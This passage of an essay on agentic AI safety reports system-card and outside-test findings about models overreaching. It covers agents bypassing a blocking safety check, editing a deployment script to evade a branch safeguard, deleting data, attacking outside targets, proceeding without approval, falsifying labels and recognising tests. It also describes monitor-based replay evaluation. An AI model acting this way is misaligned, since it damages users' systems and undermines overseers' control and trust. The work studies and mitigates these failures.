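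OpenAI estimates how often this happens by replaying real coding sessions by its own staff. It keeps the conversation up to the final turn and has each model write that turn. Another model simulates the tools, so a destructive command does no damage. A monitor rates any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

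Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. In 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Sol at level 3 or above 73 times (0.135%) and Astra 34 times (0.063%). The difference is too large to be chance. The flags cover every kind of serious misbehavior, so the rate of destructive actions must be lower.

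Replaying sessions would also be a good way to test a distilled agent. A developer could start the base, prompted and distilled models from the same point, just before a risky step. This wouldn't show how each model would have behaved before that point, and the simulation is imperfect. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs, versus 2.8% for Sol. Excluding tasks where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

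Two other tests come closer to held-out hazards, because OpenAI built them after it had finished training Astra. In the first, a second model has just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the second, the obstacle is part of the environment, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's training evidently carried over to new situations, but not completely. In one of the flagged sessions, for example, a user had asked Astra to deploy emergency changes, but a safeguard allowed deployments only from the project's main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception.

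Reports of damage have continued since then. In lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user of GPT-6 Sol says that the agent, when asked to reboot a server, wrecked systemd, the program that starts and manages a Linux server's services, at a cost of more than $10,000. A single complaint can't show how common such accidents are, but it describes the setting an operations rulebook is for.

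### Prompts that urge persistence

OpenAI suspects that Sol overreaches partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. It also observed that the problem can be worse when the system prompt emphasizes persistence.

That observation bears on whether a contrary prompt could weaken caution trained into the weights. GPT-5.6 had been trained to avoid destroying data even when the prompt didn't remind it to, but an instruction to keep going could still make its behavior worse. The instruction needn't mention safety. An operator might add "don't stop until the job is done" because an agent gives up too easily, without realizing that stopping is sometimes the safe choice.

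OpenAI reports this as an observation rather than a controlled comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear. If a distilled agent were similarly sensitive, the developer could put such an instruction in some training prompts, as in recontextualization, and pair it with examples of safe persistence. In these examples, the agent would try safe options, such as searching more widely for the missing machines, and then stop to ask.

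### Anthropic's accounts of reckless behavior

Anthropic has reported the same kind of problem. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary by an outside reader, agentic recklessness was the main alignment concern in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic uses "reckless" for actions that ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints. The virtual machine incident would count, but the home directory deletions might not, because the agent did not knowingly ignore a constraint.

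According to the summary, Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far but also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because it could do more damage when it did misbehave, it chose methods that people found harder to follow, and people had more reason to leave it unsupervised. A model that misbehaves less often can also cause more incidents if it is used more. Astra's rate of serious flags is a little under half of Sol's, so a company that gave Astra three times as many tasks would see about 40% more incidents in total.

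Later models did not improve steadily. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Mythos 5 did roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. These are overall alignment judgments, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's rates or used to estimate how often a Claude model deletes something it shouldn't.

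### What a prompt still adds to a trained model

The Astra card also directly compares trained models with and without a cautionary prompt. The prompt was the confirmation policy that OpenAI's users get by default, which tells the agent when to pause for approval. The agents worked in realistic office software, including email, web browsing and project management. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely.

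| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

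Sol took a destructive action in about one run in 35 without the policy, while neither Sol nor the two smaller GPT-5.6 models took any when given it. OpenAI had trained these models to protect data in coding tasks without extra prompting, but a prompt still made a clear difference in office software. An operator who dropped all cautionary prompts because of the coding result would have made the agent more dangerous.

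Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so training can do more than a prompt. This result isn't retention as the term is used in context distillation, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI trained Astra both to be careful and to follow such policies. The policy lowered Astra's overall rate by only 0.4 points. Whether the policy still helps prevent destructive actions can't be determined from these tasks, because Astra's rate of such actions was already zero.

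The policy's clearest remaining benefit was in unauthorized transactions, which it cut by more than a third, possibly because an agent can't work out from general principles which purchases its operator wants to approve. These figures describe the September model. OpenAI has since released successors, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers.

Two outside tests of Astra found larger effects from the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment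 might be simulated, so its behavior with a real connection is uncertain.

The institute also found that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). An agent trained with a scripted user that answers every question may learn that it can continue once it has asked. Some training tasks should therefore leave the question unanswered, so that the agent has to wait or do only the safe part of the job.

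In the other test, by Apollo Research, Astra labeled data for a simulated study of AI model welfare. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The rate in ordinary runs would have produced about 34 cases. Apollo warns that Astra often recognized that it was being tested, which makes low rates of misbehavior hard to interpret.

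If a distilled agent still does better with a prompt, its developer should find out which sentences in the prompt help. Suppose the cleanup agent causes less harm when its prompt says "list the contents of a directory before deleting it". That rule was in the rulebook and applies everywhere, so training failed to instill it and more examples might help. If the useful sentence is instead "`old_dumps` holds the only copies of last year's data", training hasn't necessarily failed, because facts about one server are better kept out of the weights.
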